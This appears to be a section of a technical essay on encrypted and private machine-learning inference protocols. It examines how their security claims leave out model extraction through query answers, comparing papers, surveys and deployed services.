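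## How do designers and operators describe this limit?

Several designers of encrypted services acknowledge that clients can learn about the model from its answers. They usually say this in a formal definition or a section on threat models. In abstracts and summaries, which far more people read, they often write that the model stays private without mentioning this exception.

### What protocol designers promise

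In *CryptoNets* (2016), Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues followed Xie and colleagues' 2014 design with a working system for recognising handwritten digits. They write in the abstract that the server never obtains "any information about the raw data nor about the prediction it made". This guarantee protects the client from the server, however many queries the client sends. The abstract contains no promise to the model's owner. CryptoNets could make about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. At that rate, a client could collect 4,000 labels in about four minutes, and Chaturvedi and colleagues used that number to copy another encrypted digit classifier.

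Later designers set out to protect the model as well. *Gazelle* (2018) presents a hybrid protocol like Delphi's. *NASS* (2020), which builds on Gazelle's protocol, describes its threat model as two parties who follow the rules but "want to learn as much information as possible from the other party". Such a client would naturally send more queries, but the description sets no limit on them and does not mention what the answers reveal.

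Faster protocols also make copying faster. According to *NASS*, the Gazelle protocol cut the time for an encrypted classification of one small photograph from more than 500 seconds to less than 13. A client that wants 12,000 answers would wait less than two days instead of 69.

In their abstract, Mishra and colleagues present Delphi as a way to run a neural network without revealing either party's data. Later in the paper, they exclude from this claim whatever the predictions reveal. They regard attacks that use predictions as a complementary problem, since these attacks also succeed against unencrypted services. They note that Delphi can be combined with defences such as differential privacy.

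Delphi's designers have also stated their goal as two rules: the client should learn only the prediction and should not learn the model's weights. For a linear model that returns scores, no protocol can satisfy both rules for long, because enough predictions determine the weights.

In Sperling and Kulkarni's example, a hospital might pay for automated skin-cancer screening, and such payments let the developer recover the cost of training. The hidden tests in their system can detect a server that leaks the model's parameters, but not a client that buys enough predictions to train a copy. Such a copy would threaten the same income.

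The table compares these statements with some from systems described earlier.

| System | Statement | Whom it protects | Leakage through answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets (2016) | Abstract | Client | Not mentioned |
| *Gazelle* (2018) | Threat model, as summarised in *NASS* | Client and server | Not mentioned |
| Delphi (2020) | Threat model | Client and server | Out of scope, left to other defences |
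| *SLIP-SEC* (2025) | Definition of a safe split | Model owner | Explicitly allowed |
| SecMoE (2026) | Security definition | Client and server | Allowed in the definition, missing from the explanation beside it |
| Gecko (2026) | Threat model | Client and server | Named, but treated as intended |
| HE-OFT (2026) | Main theorem | Organisations that train the model | A separate term that depends on the number of queries |

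HE-OFT's theorem is the only one of these statements that includes a number of queries.

### A definition that allows copying from answers

*SLIP-SEC* uses copying a language model from its answers as its standard of comparison. It considers a company that splits a model between a trusted computer and an untrusted one, such as a customer's device. The untrusted computer does most of the computation, while the trusted one holds the part that makes the model valuable.

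The definition first specifies what counts as a copy. A model's *risk* is its average error on the task. *M*<sub>1</sub> is an ε-approximation of *M*<sub>2</sub> if

$$\mathrm{risk}(M_1) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{risk}(M_2).$$

This ε is unrelated to the ε in differential privacy. If the original misclassifies 5 per cent of cases, a copy with ε = 0.1 may misclassify up to 5.5 per cent.

The split is *safe* if, for every polynomial-time attacker who has the device's part of the model and can query the whole model, another polynomial-time attacker can make a copy of about the same quality from queries alone. *SLIP-SEC* states that the device's part then "does not enable IP extraction beyond standard black-box attacks", where IP means intellectual property and a black-box attack uses only the model's answers.

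This definition makes the limit explicit, but a split that counts as safe can still leave a model easy to copy. A client can recover a linear model from its scores alone, so every split of such a model counts as safe under this definition, even one that puts the entire model on the client's device.

The definition also ignores how many queries each attacker needs, as long as the number is polynomial. Suppose that copying a model with *n* parameters takes *n*<sup>3</sup> queries from answers alone, but only *n* with the device's part. The split can still meet the definition, even though an attacker with the device's part needs a trillion times fewer queries to copy a model with a million parameters. A footnote in *SLIP-SEC* suggests a more practical standard, under which an attack is efficient only if it takes far less computation than training the model again.

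Even with a safe split, the device could solve for the weights if the messages between the two computers revealed each layer's inputs and outputs. The trusted computer therefore applies a fresh random mask to every list of numbers it sends. The proof shows that a simulator can produce a convincing imitation of the device's view from the model's input, its output and the device's own part.

The proof covers these messages, but the owner must show separately that the split is safe. *SLIP-SEC* proposes ranking the components of each weight matrix by size and keeping the largest on the trusted computer. It calls this a heuristic and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

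Even here, one sentence goes further than the definition. It introduces a protocol that "can be proven to prevent David [the untrusted party] from stealing the model", provided the split is safe. But David can satisfy every condition and still copy the model from its answers.

### How surveys assign threats to defences

Trieu and colleagues write that differential privacy protects the training records, while multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption protect the data in use during a prediction. They say the guarantee of multiparty computation does not cover "the information content of released predictions".

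The researchers also conclude that differentially private training makes a model harder to copy, but their measurements do not support this. They trained classifiers on sensor data with varying amounts of noise. The attacker queried each classifier with part of the test data and slightly altered versions of it, then trained a copy on the labels. The researchers treated a large accuracy gap between the original and the copy as a sign that copying was difficult.

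When the attacker had 30 per cent of the test data, the accuracy gap between the original model and the copy was 9.7 percentage points at the lowest noise level, where ε was in the tens of thousands, and 2.4 points at the highest. The noise made the original less accurate, so the copy needed less accuracy to match it. The gap is also a poor measure of copying, because two equally accurate models can disagree on many inputs. The experiment therefore does not show whether the noise hindered the attacker.

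In *From Models to Services*, Zhou and colleagues sort defences by the attacker they are meant to stop. These attackers include users who can only send queries and providers who run the service and see everything inside it. The survey covers eight protocols for cryptographic inference and classifies all of them as defences against the provider and none as a defence against the querying user. The text beside this classification is less accurate, because it claims that in two-party protocols "the client also learns nothing about the weights".

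Zhou and colleagues also warn that a guarantee for one component may not hold for a whole service. They cite work by Debenedetti and colleagues on filters and other components around a model. For example, an owner might train a model with differential privacy and then add a filter that blocks any passage found in the training data. If a client gets the model to repeat a passage and the filter blocks it, the client learns that the passage was in the data. Differential privacy's post-processing rule gives no protection here because the filter uses the original records again. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that security claims "must state which layers they cover and which boundaries they assume".

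OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of risks for applications that use language models. It classifies copying a model through the model's interface as "unbounded consumption", along with attacks that run up a customer's bill. This classification implies that owners should respond by limiting use rather than by encrypting.

Allen and colleagues write that an enclave makes direct theft of a model's parameters harder, but that "the interface with users still poses substantial security risk". Answers to clients' queries can expose the model, its training data, and the operator's own choices, such as how it processes requests before they reach the model. Some of these choices are politically controversial, so exposing them could damage the operator's reputation.

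Allen and colleagues define multiparty computation with the usual exception for whatever the output implies. They omit that exception shortly afterwards, when they describe private inference as working "without the provider disclosing the model weights to the user". This is literally true, since the provider discloses only answers, but a reader could easily conclude that the user cannot learn the weights.

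### What deployed services and tools protect

Private inference products also differ in whom they protect, and from whom:

| Service or tool | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests | Apple, and attackers who break into its servers |
| Nvidia's Confidential Computing | The model and users' requests | The cloud company that supplies the computers |
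| CrypTen, a library from Meta | Inputs and parameters | Another party that follows the protocol |
| Concrete-ML, a framework from Zama | Users' inputs | The server |

Apple's system keeps no user data after it answers a request. Zhou and colleagues note that Apple also publishes the software images and that the hardware proves which software it runs. These measures limit what Apple can learn about a user but not what a user can learn about Apple's model, though someone who wants a private message summarised has little reason to mind that.

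Nvidia's system lets a company hide its model from the cloud provider whose computers it rents, but it doesn't address the threat from the company's own users, who still receive the model's answers. Allen and colleagues add that today's enclaves mainly resist software attacks, so the company still has to trust the cloud provider to keep attackers away from the machines.

Trieu and colleagues note that CrypTen's answers still allow a client to copy the model, and that CrypTen does not enable protection against malicious parties by default. The default guarantee therefore does not cover a client that alters its shares, as in the attack on Delphi. Concrete-ML compiles a model to run on encrypted inputs but, they also note, does not encrypt or secure the model itself. This is no problem if the owner runs the server, but an owner who rents one needs some other protection.

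None of these protections limits what the answers reveal about the people in the training data. Allen and colleagues describe how an enclave could protect those people better. If the owner trains the model inside the enclave, the hardware can sign a statement about the program it runs. Before sending her record, a patient could have her software use this statement to check that the program trains with differential privacy, deletes the records afterwards and lets only approved hospitals use the model. She would then have to trust the hardware instead of the owner's word.

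Allen and colleagues say it is an open question which signed statements would give a person meaningful assurance. A statement about differential privacy, for example, would have to specify ε, δ, and what counts as one record.

### Is it misleading to write that the model stays private?

Designers have good reasons to write security proofs that do not cover attacks using only the service's answers. The same protocol can evaluate a linear classifier, which a client can copy after a few hundred scores, or a pseudorandom function, which a client cannot learn from any feasible number of answers. The protocol's designer therefore cannot set one query limit that suits both. An unencrypted service with the same interface would give out the same answers, so the encryption does not cause the leak.

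But the two problems affect each other more than the word "complementary" suggests. Encryption prevents the server from using some of the usual defences, such as checking queries for suspicious patterns. Defences can also greatly change a protocol's performance, as returning only labels does in HE-OFT. The speed reported for a protocol that returns scores may therefore not apply to a service that owners would want to sell.

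Whether the omission misleads readers depends on what they are buying. Suppose a provider tells a hospital, "We never see your patients' records." This is accurate if the encryption is sound and the hospital's software does not reveal how it reacts to replies. Other clients may copy the model, but that does not expose the records the hospital sends, so a warning about model extraction would only confuse the hospital.

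Suppose the company that owns the diagnostic model considers buying encryption software advertised with the claim "Your model stays private." If the model is a linear classifier with 768 features and returns scores, the claim is false after 769 well-chosen queries, because a client can then recover the parameters. The claim is much more defensible for a deep network that returns only labels, because recovering its parameters can take billions of queries. But a company that sells predictions probably cares more about a rival copying the model's behaviour, and it can't tell from the claim how difficult that would be.

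The same sentence is not a promise to patients whose records a hospital supplied for training, though the hospital might read it as one. This is true for any interface, because an attacker may need only one label to test whether a patient's record was in the data.

A more accurate sentence would be "Clients learn nothing about your model beyond what its answers reveal." Protocol designers can write this without knowing anything about the model, and the exception is short enough for an abstract. Promising more in the abstract is therefore hard to defend, even when the threat model includes the exception.

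The seller of a finished service can be more specific, because it knows the model and the interface. For HE-OFT's four-class news classifier, it could write: "Each client receives at most 1,300 labels and no scores. In our tests, making a copy that agreed with the model nine times out of ten took about 12,000 labels." The buyer can then see that ten clients who pooled their labels would have enough to make such a copy, and can ask how skilled the attacker in the tests was.
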